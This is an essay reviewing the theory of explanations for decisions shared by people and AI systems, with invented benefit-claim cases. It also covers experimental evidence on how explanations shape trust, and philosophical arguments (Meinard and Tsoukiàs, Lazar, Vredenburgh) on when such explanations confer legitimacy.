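# When Explanations Make Shared Human-AI Decisions Legitimate: Concepts, Evidence and Audit Criteria

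## Decisions shared by people and AI systems, and who is owed an explanation

In a shared decision, an AI system supplies a score, a recommendation or a written rationale, and a person with the formal power to decide can follow or ignore it. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of experiments with human participants, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) say decisions are shared because full automation raises safety, ethical and legal concerns and people make mistakes when they work without help. The software is often called a "decision tool". In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) call this a misuse of language because the tool produces a recommendation and somebody else decides. They add that this does not make the decisions any less consequential.

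Some of these decisions are high-stakes, meaning that they can seriously affect someone's health, liberty, income or rights and are hard to reverse. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (Ferreira and Monteiro, 2021) uses a looser test, whether a decision could significantly affect people's lives. The definition here includes reversibility because people need less protection from an error that an office can undo the next morning than from one that makes them lose their home.

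In diagnosis, a doctor enters a patient's data and the system returns the most likely illness or a set of possible treatments. In credit, a model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and the lender considers the estimate when deciding whether to grant the loan. In criminal courts, a judge may consult a predicted risk of reoffending before granting bail or passing sentence. In welfare, an officer receives a score or recommendation on a claim and then decides whether to pay the benefit.

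The field that supplies explanations for such systems, explainable AI (XAI), took its name from a 2016 call for proposals by the US defence research agency DARPA, which wanted systems that people could understand and trust. Much of the law and theory that followed has instead addressed machines that decide alone. Tajouri and colleagues observe that the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, covers only fully automated decisions, which they describe as relatively rare in practice. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also assumes full automation, for simplicity, and acknowledges that the assumption is often unrealistic. When a human has the final say, the person affected also needs to understand what that human did with the recommendation. If a loan is refused this way, an explanation of the calculation alone leaves out the human judgement that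 made the refusal official.

The EU's AI Act covers some decisions shared by people and AI systems. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* applies to decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of most of the high-risk systems the Act lists. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they may ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

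### Three recipients

In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) start from the question of who an explanation is for and distinguish six roles: the people who create a machine learning system, operate it, make decisions with its help, are affected by those decisions, supplied its training data, or examine it from outside. One person can hold several roles. Three recipients matter most for legitimacy, and they want explanations for different purposes.

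To decide well, the decider must judge whether to trust the system's recommendation in the case at hand, usually in a hurry. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) describes such users, including doctors and bankers, as strong on their own subject and weak on the technology. The decider must also explain the decision to others. Ferreira and Monteiro point out that doctors and criminal investigators must justify their decisions with or without software, and that if a system influenced a decision, the justification should include its part. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) uses the term "explainer-of-record" for workers who must pass an AI system's decisions on to customers, and reports that some of them had to explain decisions they could neither fully understand nor repair.

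The affected person is typically a layperson with no access to the system. Tomsett and colleagues list curiosity among the motives for seeking an explanation, along with the wish to challenge or change the decision. A loan applicant may want to know how to get a lower risk score, while a defendant may want to show that the court discriminated. These aims require different information. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that challenging a decision in particular requires its rationale, not only information about the system.

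The reviewer (an auditor, a regulator, an appeal body) examines the decision afterwards. Tomsett and colleagues say that, for this purpose, a system must either store its explanations with its outputs or be able to regenerate them, and a regenerated explanation should be identical to the one people saw at the time. They acknowledge that this could take a great deal of resources with models that keep updating. US law has a similar requirement. In *Record Sufficiency*, an independent researcher's proposal for what decision records should contain, Brandes (2026) cites the US Supreme Court's rule that courts review an agency's action on the grounds the agency invoked when it acted. Brandes notes that a record written afterwards may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation.

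It is not always obvious who holds which role. The bank employee who talks to an applicant may only relay a result based on a rule that senior staff set, so Tomsett and colleagues treat the senior staff as the deciders. They disagreed among themselves about who decides in medicine, where the doctor chooses based on the system's advice and is accountable for the choice, but the patient has the final say on treatment. An explanation given only to the doctor therefore does not reach the patient, who is both a decider and affected by the decision.

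The recipients' interests also differ. A lender may fear that applicants who understand the model will game it. Dhar and colleagues worry about a less obvious problem, which they illustrate with an imagined hospital model that predicts readmission after heart failure. The designers pick the clinician as the user, which seems natural, and then choose all the content and format to suit the clinician. The explanation leaves out the patient, whom the prediction is about, altogether.

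### What an explanation can look like

Tajouri and colleagues illustrate many kinds of explanation with a single loan application, so the differences are easy to see. The applicant has an income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults.

A feature attribution divides the model's score among the inputs. In one version of the example, the model starts from a base value of 0.4; the defaults add 0.3, the low income adds 0.2, and the stable job subtracts 0.1. The total of 0.8 is above the lender's threshold, so the lender refuses. SHAP, a common method, calculates each input's share by averaging its marginal contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could enter. This kind of attribution covers one case, while other methods describe a model's behaviour across all cases, which is more useful to a developer or an auditor than to the applicant.

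A heat map does something similar for images by colouring the regions that most influenced the output. On a chest X-ray, the doctor still has to work out what those regions mean medically. Lai and colleagues note that highlighted areas in images can be noisier and more confusing than highlighted words in a text.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have led to a different decision. For example, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned at least 1,200 a month and had no defaults in the past year. This is often the most practical explanation for an applicant because it offers recourse, meaning something they can change to get a different decision next time. It does not show whether the 1,200 threshold is justified or whether the lender had the right income on file.

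A generated text rationale gives reasons for an output in ordinary prose, for example that the applicant's income is below the required minimum and that two recent defaults suggest a high risk of non-payment. Lai and colleagues distinguish rationales generated by a model from those written by human experts, and only the generated kind is practical to attach to every case. Dhar and colleagues consider generated rationales the easiest format for lay readers but also a risky one, since fluent text can omit uncertainty or misdescribe the computation. The loan rationale above would read the same even if income and defaults had not determined the score.

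A display of evidence gives the decision-maker material to examine instead of describing the model. Ferreira and Monteiro discuss CheXplain, a prototype that other researchers built for physicians who are not radiologists. It labels areas of a chest X-ray with the system's finding for each and shows comparison images beside them, so that physicians can check whether the system's use of "unlikely" and "definitely" matches their own. A related technique shows similar past cases with known outcomes, such as the actual prices of comparable houses next to a predicted house price.

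Dhar and colleagues suggest counterfactuals for deciders and affected people, and most attributions for developers and auditors, but only as a starting point. Their caution seems right. An organisation that sends a claimant a bar chart made for a developer has not adapted the explanation to the claimant.

### Models people can read, and explanations added afterwards

Any of these formats can be used with two different kinds of system. One is the inherently interpretable model, whose workings a person can follow directly. Tajouri and colleagues give a formula in which the score falls by 0.2 for each unit of income and by 0.3 for each unit of good credit history, and rises by 0.5 for each recent default. Anyone with the applicant's data can recompute the score.

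A neural network with a great many parameters doesn't offer this, so developers add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. LIME, for example, slightly varies the applicant's data, collects the network's output for each variation, and fits a simple formula to those outputs. The formula looks much like the interpretable model above, but it only approximates the network's behaviour for data close to the applicant's, and the network never used it.

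Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that developers in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare should build interpretable models from the start, and that explaining opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that marginally different inputs can yield dramatically different explanations even when the prediction stays the same. How much accuracy developers lose by using interpretable models depends on the data. Lai and colleagues report that simple models can compete with deep learning when a task has few features, which is much more true of the lender's task above than of the radiologist's.

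However, *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for bringing explanation methods under one framework, argues that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically meets the recipient's need. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of an applicant who is truthfully told that her income is below the required threshold, but is no better off because she does not know who set the threshold or why it has that value.

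### An invented benefit claim

In this invented case, a benefit officer reviews a claim for disability benefit. A model scores the claim 80 based on two inputs, a gap in the claimant's medical records (A) and recent part-time earnings (B). The agency has set the system to recommend refusal for scores above 60. The officer sees the score, the recommendation and a short generated rationale, and is free to reject the recommendation. The claimant gets a letter, and a tribunal may review the case.

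For this claim, a feature attribution would show how much A and B each moved the score from the model's base value. A counterfactual would name a change in A or B that lowers the score to 60 or less. A display of evidence would show the officer the medical file and the earnings record on screen, with the missing months marked.

A gap in the records is hard for the officer to interpret, because it can mean that the claimant was well or that a clinic failed to send its files. The claimant may be the only person who knows which, but can explain the gap only if told in the letter that it affected the decision. The tribunal will want to know what the officer saw on screen when making the decision, and whether the officer did more than accept the recommendation.

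### Five requirements

Five requirements for legitimate explanations recur in the literature. In this case, legitimate means that the agency exercises its power over the claimant rightfully and does not merely get her to accept the result.

- Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what produced the system's output, so that a rationale which blames the earnings fails if the gap in the records drove the score.
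- Justification consists of reasons that show a decision to be acceptable under the rules that govern it, here the rules on who is entitled to disability benefit.
- Verifiability is the property of an explanation that lets the decider check the recommendation independently, for instance by opening the medical file.
- Contestability is the affected person's practical ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed.
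- Answerability is the arrangement by which an identified person or body must give account of a decision and can be made to correct it.

No accepted standard lists these five together. The grouping draws on ideas from philosophy, law and research on human-AI interaction, where they mostly appear alone or in pairs. Faithfulness is a concern of technical researchers. Brandes reports that Henin and Le Métayer consider explainability insufficient to make algorithmic decision systems legitimate, and name justifiability and contestability as the key requirements. Tajouri and colleagues base their account of justification on Habermas's philosophy of communication and Perelman's theory of legal argument. Schmude et al. (2025) distinguish explainability, which serves understanding, from contestability, which allows people to challenge and appeal decisions. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking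 Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that explanations alone provide only weak grounds for overturning a decision.

Verifiability has the least precedent as a condition of legitimacy, although *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) comes close by requiring that an explanation carry enough information for people to verify its validity and support objections. Answerability goes back to the political scientist Mark Bovens, whose definition Brandes quotes: an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) groups the conditions differently, focusing on reasons, a credible second look and a remedy. These overlap with justification, contestability and answerability but leave out faithfulness and verifiability.

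## What it means to call an explanation legitimate

"Legitimate" has two senses, and an explanation can be legitimate in one but not the other. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among people subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. Normative legitimacy means that the holder does exercise it rightfully, whatever people believe. Researchers can measure perceived legitimacy with a questionnaire, but a high score doesn't establish normative legitimacy, which requires an argument about what makes power rightful.

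The first sense comes from sociology. Max Weber held that modern rule by law depends on people's belief in the propriety of its institutions. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Gilad Abiri takes his definition from a later theorist, David Beetham, and adds Tom Tyler's finding that people comply with authorities because they regard them and their procedures as proper, not only because the outcomes suit them. Abiri writes that legitimacy in this sense is about "recognition, not metaphysical correctness", and asks whether the public recognises the authority of AI systems that rank, flag and recommend.

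His discussion of "legitimacy-washing" concerns organisations that publish policies and set up review boards that change little. Such displays raise perceived legitimacy while they look credible and lower it once people see that they are for show. This is a problem for the belief definition, under which an undiscovered sham is as legitimate as real oversight. Most people would say the sham was illegitimate all along, but that judgement requires the normative sense of the word.

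Theorists have long disagreed about what makes power rightful. Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *What is legitimate decision support?*, divide the theories into substantive ones, which judge a decision by its outcome, and procedural ones, which judge it by how people reached it. They imagine a majority voting to deny a minority access to education and health insurance. A procedural theorist might call the result legitimate, but a substantive theorist could not. Many theories mix the two. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, adds that those who govern must be able to explain their decisions to the people they govern.

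### Legality, accuracy, alignment and trust

Legality is easily confused with both senses of legitimacy. An office can follow every rule in force and still act wrongfully, as in the vote against the minority. Legal form can also lead people to see an office as legitimate with little substance behind it. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang among respondents in China, in which legality raised the perceived legitimacy even of online censorship, although it came without rights guarantees or independent courts. The effect was smaller than that of fair treatment, such as being given a voice and shown respect.

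Accuracy depends only on the outcome of a decision. If an officer tossed a coin and refused a claim that should have been refused, the refusal would be accurate, but nobody would think it a proper use of power. An officer who follows a fair procedure honestly and carefully will sometimes get a case wrong, but that alone doesn't take away the agency's right to decide, provided someone can correct the mistake.

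Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely under evaluation. Legitimacy, for Abiri, concerns who has the right to set and enforce those objectives, and whether the people living under the system accept that authority. His main evidence is social media. Platforms greatly widened access and made it easier to speak and organise, yet the public came to question why a handful of firms should control who is visible online. The example is weaker than he suggests, because many critics also complained about what the ranking systems did. But the distinction does not depend on this example. Even if a model could predict entitlement perfectly in the invented benefit claim, people could still question who set the refusal threshold at 60.

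Trust is an expectation that a person or system will do a job well or honestly. A claimant may trust the model's arithmetic but think the agency had no right to run the model on her medical file. She may also accept a tribunal's right to rule while expecting it to get her case wrong. The distinction between trust and legitimacy matters because most of the experiments discussed below measure trust.

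### The decision, the power and the explanation framework

Even when people keep the two senses apart, they can disagree because they are judging different things. One person may be judging a decision, such as the refusal of a woman's benefit claim, which is legitimate if the officer reached it properly under the rules on entitlement. Another may be judging the agency's power to decide. Parliament may have authorised the agency to rule on claims without considering whether a model should score them. A third may be judging the explanation framework, which consists of the explanations and the procedures and rules that govern who receives them, when, and what recipients can do with them.

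Calling an explanation legitimate is shorthand for a judgement about the framework it belongs to. Strictly, a sentence or a bar chart is neither legitimate nor illegitimate. The same sentence helps a claimant if it comes with a way to appeal, but not if it sits in a file that nobody opens.

Good procedures can't make up for a missing right to decide. Meta created an Oversight Board, a court-like body that issues reasoned opinions on what the company removes from its platforms. Abiri grants that such procedures can reduce arbitrariness and may legitimate how a company moderates content, but he argues that they can't justify the company having so much power over public speech.

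### A justification that has faced its critics

Meinard and Tsoukiàs offer the most developed account of legitimacy for advice to decision makers. They write about human analysts who advise clients, but they define decision support as recommendations based on theory and data, a definition that also fits an AI system's output well. They start from the idea that a model can be valid, meaning sound for the analyst and useful to the client, and still fail among the other people it affects.

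This account takes its idea of justification from theories of deliberative democracy, which try to show how people with different moral views can reach decisions acceptable to all of them. The rival theories of legitimacy then supply arguments for use in a justification. One agency may justify its use of a model by showing that its procedure is lawful, another by showing that claimants' welfare improves, and most will need some of both. Because an argument that is incoherent or persuades nobody justifies nothing, the account adds an effectiveness condition, which requires the justification to convince the people the adviser is dealing with.

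Taken alone, this would make the best manipulator the most legitimate adviser. It also doesn't specify whom the adviser must convince. John Rawls's answer was all "reasonable" citizens, which Meinard and Tsoukiàs reject because many incompatible groups call themselves reasonable. They address both problems with what they call a truthfulness condition. The adviser must actively seek as many and as varied counterarguments as possible, including from outsiders and people at the margins of the process, and defend the justification against them. Manipulators stress what is convenient and omit the rest, so searching for what they left out should expose them.

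A critic might ask whether five minutes of searching for objections would be enough. Nobody can collect every possible objection, so on this account the aim is the best justification achievable for now. That justification stays provisional because a new objection may defeat it.

Meinard and Tsoukiàs apply the account to COMPAS, a risk score that US judges have used. They object that somebody imposed one view of fairness without discussion or explanation. Critics usually call the tool unfair to Black defendants, but fairness has several formal definitions, many of them incompatible, and the tool's defenders can choose a different one. Meinard and Tsoukiàs propose looking for the criticisms and answering them, even if this means changing the procedure or the decision.

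This is attractive because a court or agency can act on it without first deciding which theory of fairness is true, but that doesn't show that the two conditions are enough.

### Three invented cases

Suppose the gap in the claimant's medical records drove her score, but the agency sends her a letter saying that an experienced officer studied the whole file and refused the claim because of her earnings. Nobody studied the file. The letter is kind and clear, and she decides not to appeal. After the agency starts sending letters like this, complaints fall by a third.

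The letter has raised perceived legitimacy and lowered normative legitimacy for the same reason. If a clinic failed to send its files, the claimant now has no reason to say so. The effectiveness condition is clearly met. The truthfulness condition, despite its name, requires only that the adviser look for objections, not that the adviser's statements be true. A wide enough search might uncover the lie, for example if the agency asked former officers how reviews really work. But an agency that invites objections only to its stated reasons will receive many about earnings, and may answer them all well without uncovering the lie. The account must also require that the stated reasons are the ones that led to the decision. For the system's part in the decision, that condition is faithfulness.

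In the second case, the claimant isn't entitled to the benefit, and the officer refuses it for the right reasons. The agency sends her a one-line letter because the company that supplied the model treats its workings as a trade secret. The explanation framework is illegitimate because she can't tell this refusal from a mistaken one. If one refusal in twenty were wrong, all twenty letters would look the same, and the person best placed to find the error would have no information to find it with. A strict substantive theorist would not object, because the decision is correct.

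Some secrecy has a good purpose. An agency that investigates fraud can't publish every signal it looks for. This may justify telling the claimant less, but the agency should still show the grounds for its decision to a reviewer who must keep them confidential.

In the third case, a hospital hires a contractor to rank referrals by urgency. The contractor starts removing low-scoring patients from the waiting list, though no one gave it the right to do so. It sends each of them an accurate account of the inputs, the score and the medical reasons, invites objections and answers them patiently. Most of the patients are satisfied.

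The explanations are true, and the justification may even be medically sound. But if a patient asked who had authorised the removal, the contractor would have no answer and the justification would fail. Meinard and Tsoukiàs can therefore account for what is wrong only if someone asks, although the contractor lacked authority before then. Including who decided and under what authority in an explanation can help by making this lack of authority visible.

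The effectiveness condition is also too demanding in one respect. On this account, a justification that survives a thorough search for objections will by definition convince everyone. This seems optimistic about people who have just lost their income, and it would let anyone who refused to be persuaded veto the legitimacy of a sound decision. The obvious fix is to ask for reasons that a fair-minded person without a stake could accept, but this brings back the "reasonable" citizen that the account was meant to avoid.

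The conditions therefore do not suffice. They test reasons well, as long as the stated reasons are the real ones and the decider had the authority to decide.

### Experiments on explanations and belief

Meinard and Tsoukiàs also doubt that people have settled views about legitimacy. Some form an opinion only when a researcher asks, and may change it when they receive information, "perhaps even if this information is irrelevant". Experiments with placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content, test a similar possibility.

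The idea goes back to a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. A researcher asked people who were about to use a library copying machine if she could go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she gave the empty reason that she had to make copies.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in software. Three groups of ten people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and the third read how the app calculated calories and how certain it was.

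Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four of the ten people in each of the other groups did. Two people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who had read empty explanations and all ten who had read real ones. The groups are too small for statistical tests, and none were run. All the participants had an IT background, and choosing lunch is a low-stakes decision. In Langer's study people accepted empty reasons more readily when the favour was small, so the effect may weaken where more is at stake.

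A larger experiment supports part of the finding. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to claim Social Security, the public pension. Participants practised on ten cases, then did ten more without help. During practice, one group received empty explanations (for example, filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits), another received informative ones (for example, this person will live long, so larger monthly payments are worth the wait), and the third received none. On the unaided cases, the average error was 3.05 years with empty explanations, 2.87 with none and 2.52 with informative ones.

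The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, although only the informative explanations had helped. Contrary to the hypothesis, empty explanations did not make people more satisfied with the practice section than no explanations. The study therefore firmly supports the claim that satisfaction ratings fail to distinguish good explanations from empty ones, but gives less support to the claim that any explanation makes people more satisfied.

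*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) used survey experiments to test citizens' reactions to two government decisions, a refused visa, where the official has little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where the official has a lot. Explaining the algorithm's decision did more for trust than making the algorithm accessible. Some of the gain extended to the human decision maker. This matters for shared decisions because explaining the software may increase trust in an official without explaining the official's own reasoning. The effects differed between the two scenarios.

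FORRT's atlas of replication studies lists one replication of *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Fang and colleagues (2025) again found that explanations raised trust, but in their data, access to the algorithm also mattered. FORRT classes the outcome as mixed.

In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), Dutch researchers report two representative surveys that tested a mock version of a recommender system the police use. In the first, with 717 people, some read about the procedure, some read the rationale for the recommendation and some read both. Every version raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second survey, with 1,005 people, added instructions for getting the result people wanted. An early abstract of the work, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), describes the effect of this addition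 as "limited but real". The researchers suggest that citizens may respond to the government's visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If they are right, an agency could earn the same trust with a letter that showed this effort but gave the wrong reasons.

Explanations may have only modest effects. In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) added a non-technical explanation to neutral descriptions of six systems, using representative samples from France, Germany and Italy. People became modestly more willing to delegate decisions to the systems, but their worries about privacy persisted. The increase came mainly from warmer attitudes towards the systems and less from changes in beliefs about them.

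The most worrying results come from a study by the UK's financial regulator, *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). In it, 8,860 adults imagined themselves as applicants in five credit decisions, three of them wrong, and accepted or challenged each one. The comparison group saw an overview of the data available to the algorithm and judged 82% of the decisions correctly. Three other groups saw which facts the algorithm used and how much they counted, and one of these also saw the exact decision rule. These groups were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to feel confident about challenging a wrong decision and 12 to 16 points more likely to call the information sufficient, but their judgements were 3 to 7 points less accurate.

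| Measure | Data overview | With the decision rule added |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions judged correctly | 82% | 7 points lower |
| Confident of challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 4 points higher |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | 16 points higher |
| Challenged a refusal that ignored a £280,000 income | 51% | 20 points lower |

Belton and colleagues suspect that people who see a rule check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is sensible. Two of the fuller explanations did make people slightly better at spotting incorrect data. The credit decisions were simulated, so no participant stood to lose a loan. Still, an agency that asked these participants only whether the information was sufficient would have picked the version with the decision rule, even though they judged worst overall with it.

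In an image-classification experiment reported in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants who saw explanations that made little sense to humans significantly underestimated the system's accuracy. This reaction offers some protection against nonsense, but it also means that a faithful explanation of a system with strange methods may make people trust the system less than its results deserve. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak) found that merely believing an explanation was available gave people an illusory sense of understanding, which could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds.

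### Why belief still matters

Institutions should care about perceived legitimacy as well as about being right. Tyler's work, as Abiri reports it, links voluntary compliance and cooperation to people's belief that an authority is proper, and without that compliance and cooperation a decision that is rightful on paper can fail. Around 1970 the New York fire department commissioned the RAND Corporation to work out where its fire stations should go. Meinard and Tsoukiàs call the study technically successful, but it set off disputes with politicians and trade unions that drastically reduced the effect of its solutions.

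Shared decisions depend more directly on cooperation. A claimant who thinks the agency has already made up its mind has little reason to press her clinic for missing records, so the officer decides from an incomplete file. Low perceived legitimacy can also be evidence, because if many claimants in one region think the refusals are arbitrary, they may have noticed something that the agency's own statistics don't show. Abiri's three regulatory principles (integration, familiarity and contestation) are meant to give the public grounds for recognising authority as rightful, though he accepts that the law can't create trust.

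An institution that focuses on making people believe its decisions are legitimate has an incentive to send a soothing letter instead of reviewing the file again, because the letter takes less work. Eiband and colleagues propose that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. An agency could do the same in its own surveys. If claimants rate an empty letter as highly as an informative one, their ratings don't measure the quality of the agency's explanations.

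## The argument that legitimate power must explain itself

Lazar argues that the duty to explain comes with power itself. People who govern others need what he calls procedural legitimacy and proper authority. They have these only if competent members of the community can determine that they do, which requires that those in power can explain their decisions. An office whose decisions nobody can explain therefore lacks legitimacy, however good the decisions are. Because the duty comes with power, a survey of whether claimants believe in an agency cannot show whether it owes them an explanation.

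### From power to publicity

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. To govern is to settle, implement and enforce the norms that determine how an institution works. COMPAS shows how software can concentrate such power. Influencing bail decisions in many US jurisdictions at once used to require going through legislatures and courts. Now the head of Northpointe, which owns COMPAS, can do it by telling the company's engineers to adopt one understanding of fairness instead of another.

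Lazar accepts that power can do good, for example by protecting the weak. But he thinks power over others needs defending, because the person subject to it risks wrongful interference, stands below someone who ought to be an equal, and belongs to a community that doesn't fully govern itself. A good enough result can outweigh these objections but not remove them. To remove them, those who hold power must also use it properly and be entitled to use it.

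Procedural legitimacy means using power in the right way. It is narrower than normative legitimacy because it leaves out the right to decide. The powerful must keep within set limits, follow rules that people know in advance, and treat like cases alike. A person who faces an adverse decision must be able to see the evidence and reasons for it and mount a defence. Someone must also be able to enforce these standards and ultimately replace those in power. Proper authority is the right to exercise the power at all, and for governing power Lazar grounds it in democratic authorisation. On this account, the hypothetical contractor who removed patients from a hospital waiting list was in the wrong from the start, whether or not a patient asked about its authority.

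The second premise, the publicity requirement, is that the people who authorise a power must be able to determine that its holders use it legitimately and with proper authority. Lazar imagines a state that does good things but whose citizens have no way to tell whether it follows proper procedures or has any right to act. He finds it almost true by definition that such a state lacks both legitimacy and proper authority, and then argues for each claim separately.

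Procedure requires explanation partly for a practical reason, because citizens can't hold officials to rules without knowing whether the officials follow them. Lazar adds that equality depends in part on how people understand their relationship, so a citizen who can't tell whether officials treat her as an equal doesn't enjoy equality with them.

On authority, Lazar compares authorisation to consent. Consent counts for little when the person giving it doesn't know what she is agreeing to, and other people need to be able to see that she has given it. If you lend a friend your car while you are abroad and tell nobody else, a neighbour who sees him driving away has good reason to stop him. In another example, a town uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables, notifies only those residents, and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop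 but can't prove his appointment. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give him authority and failed.

Perhaps the constable in the example does have authority, and you have an excellent excuse for ignoring him because you couldn't have known about it. Secrecy would then make his authority useless without destroying it. Lazar's conclusion can survive this reading, because nobody can correct or dismiss officials whose conduct nobody can examine, and officials whom nobody can correct already fail the test of procedural legitimacy. The rest of the argument needs only this more modest claim.

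### What the powerful must explain, and to whom

Lazar defines explaining as giving an audience information from which it can reach a justified understanding. A feeling of understanding isn't enough, so the empty explanations that satisfied people in the experiments above don't qualify. What an explanation should contain depends on what the audience needs to find out, in this case whether officials are using their power properly.

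Citizens need to know which rules the system applied and whether anyone altered them to suit the software. Robodebt, an automated Australian system, sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits, and an explanation of its decisions showed that it applied an income-averaging rule it should not have applied. Citizens also need to know what data the system used, since some data is improper evidence even if it predicts well. Lazar's example is using someone's browsing history to judge their creditworthiness. To check that similar cases are treated alike, a reviewer can change a feature such as race and see whether the outcome changes. Lazar admits that this test has limits, because models are good at inferring race from other information.

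He also asks whether the decision was robust. A tiny change in the data might have reversed it, or an engineer might have chosen arbitrarily between equally accurate models that would have reached different decisions about this person. He asks, too, whether the system relies on a correlation when the decision depends on a cause, as when an official must judge whether something was a person's own fault. Finally, an audit trail should connect the decision to the people who made it, to whoever authorised them, and ultimately to the public.

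Lazar insists that none of this requires a detailed technical account of how a complex model works. That is easy to accept for the rules, the data and the audit trail, which mostly require good record-keeping, but harder for robustness and reasons. He himself wants developers, where possible, to build models in which people can identify how much each feature contributed to the result, and a large neural network doesn't readily allow this. His argument therefore supports a duty to keep and disclose records much more firmly than a duty to explain the model.

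Officials owe these explanations mainly to the whole political community, because they act with its authority. They also owe one to the affected person, but mostly because that person is a member of it. An office therefore doesn't have to explain every decision, as long as it can when asked, and explaining the system as a whole will often be enough. It can write for a reasonably competent citizen without tailoring the text to each reader. When it has good reason for secrecy, it can explain itself in confidence to elected representatives, as Lazar thinks armed forces should do when AI helps them choose how to act against an enemy.

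Lazar says that when a decision is right but the process was illegitimate, the affected person will often have no valid complaint of her own, although the rest of the community clearly does. If this applies to the invented claimant who wasn't entitled to the benefit and received a one-line refusal, she has no special claim to an explanation, which is odd because she has the most at stake.

### A right held by the affected person

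Vredenburgh (2022) makes this argument in *The Right to Explanation*. In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a scoring model intended to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

Vredenburgh bases her answer on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to tell decision-makers what matters to them, including when an institution makes its rules. They also need to know the rules well enough to plan around them and to be able to get mistakes corrected. The interest is weightiest in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private firms as well as government offices. On the account she adopts, an interest becomes a right if it is weighty and under threat, the proposed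 protection is necessary, and the burden of providing it is tolerable.

She also considers whether explanations are necessary or whether evidence could be enough. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most rejected applicants don't have a parent who can do this. An applicant who learns only that a test score or credit score counted against them is unlikely to know what it was supposed to measure, or that it measures it badly. They need to know why the employer considered the score relevant.

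Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to state the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. To help people plan ahead, she wants them to also explain what generally causes the outcome the rule is meant to select for, such as the habits that make people likely to repay a loan. Applicants who know these causes can become better borrowers. If they are given only a counterfactual about one model's output, they learn which figure to change and may change it without becoming more likely to repay.

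Cost is the hardest condition to meet, because tailoring an explanation to every person would be too expensive and a general description of the rules may mean nothing to the people who need it. Vredenburgh proposes combining general descriptions with experts whom people can consult for free. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, it refused people for "failure to cooperate", and they no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing. An adviser who sees many such refusals can also notice a pattern that no single claimant could. In the Robodebt case, campaigners publicised the general method of calculation, which enabled people to correct mistakes without the details of their own file.

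Vredenburgh supports the claim that the burden is tolerable by pointing to existing laws that require reasons. These laws are good evidence for the explanations but weaker evidence for the experts, which most of them don't require. Complex models raise another problem, since a simple rule may describe them only roughly. Vredenburgh tolerates some inaccuracy when an institution distributes benefits such as jobs. When it distributes harms or entitlements and the stakes are high, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to comply. This limit on AI is stricter than any that Lazar's argument establishes.

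### Whether good results are enough

Lazar argues that an agency owes the claimant more than a sound justification of the result. Showing her why she wasn't entitled to the benefit settles only whether the decision was right, and leaves open how officials reached it and whether they had the authority. He adds that people may need an explanation most when the decision was wrong, and a wrong decision has no sound justification. Someone who played no part in a decision can also write a justification for it afterwards.

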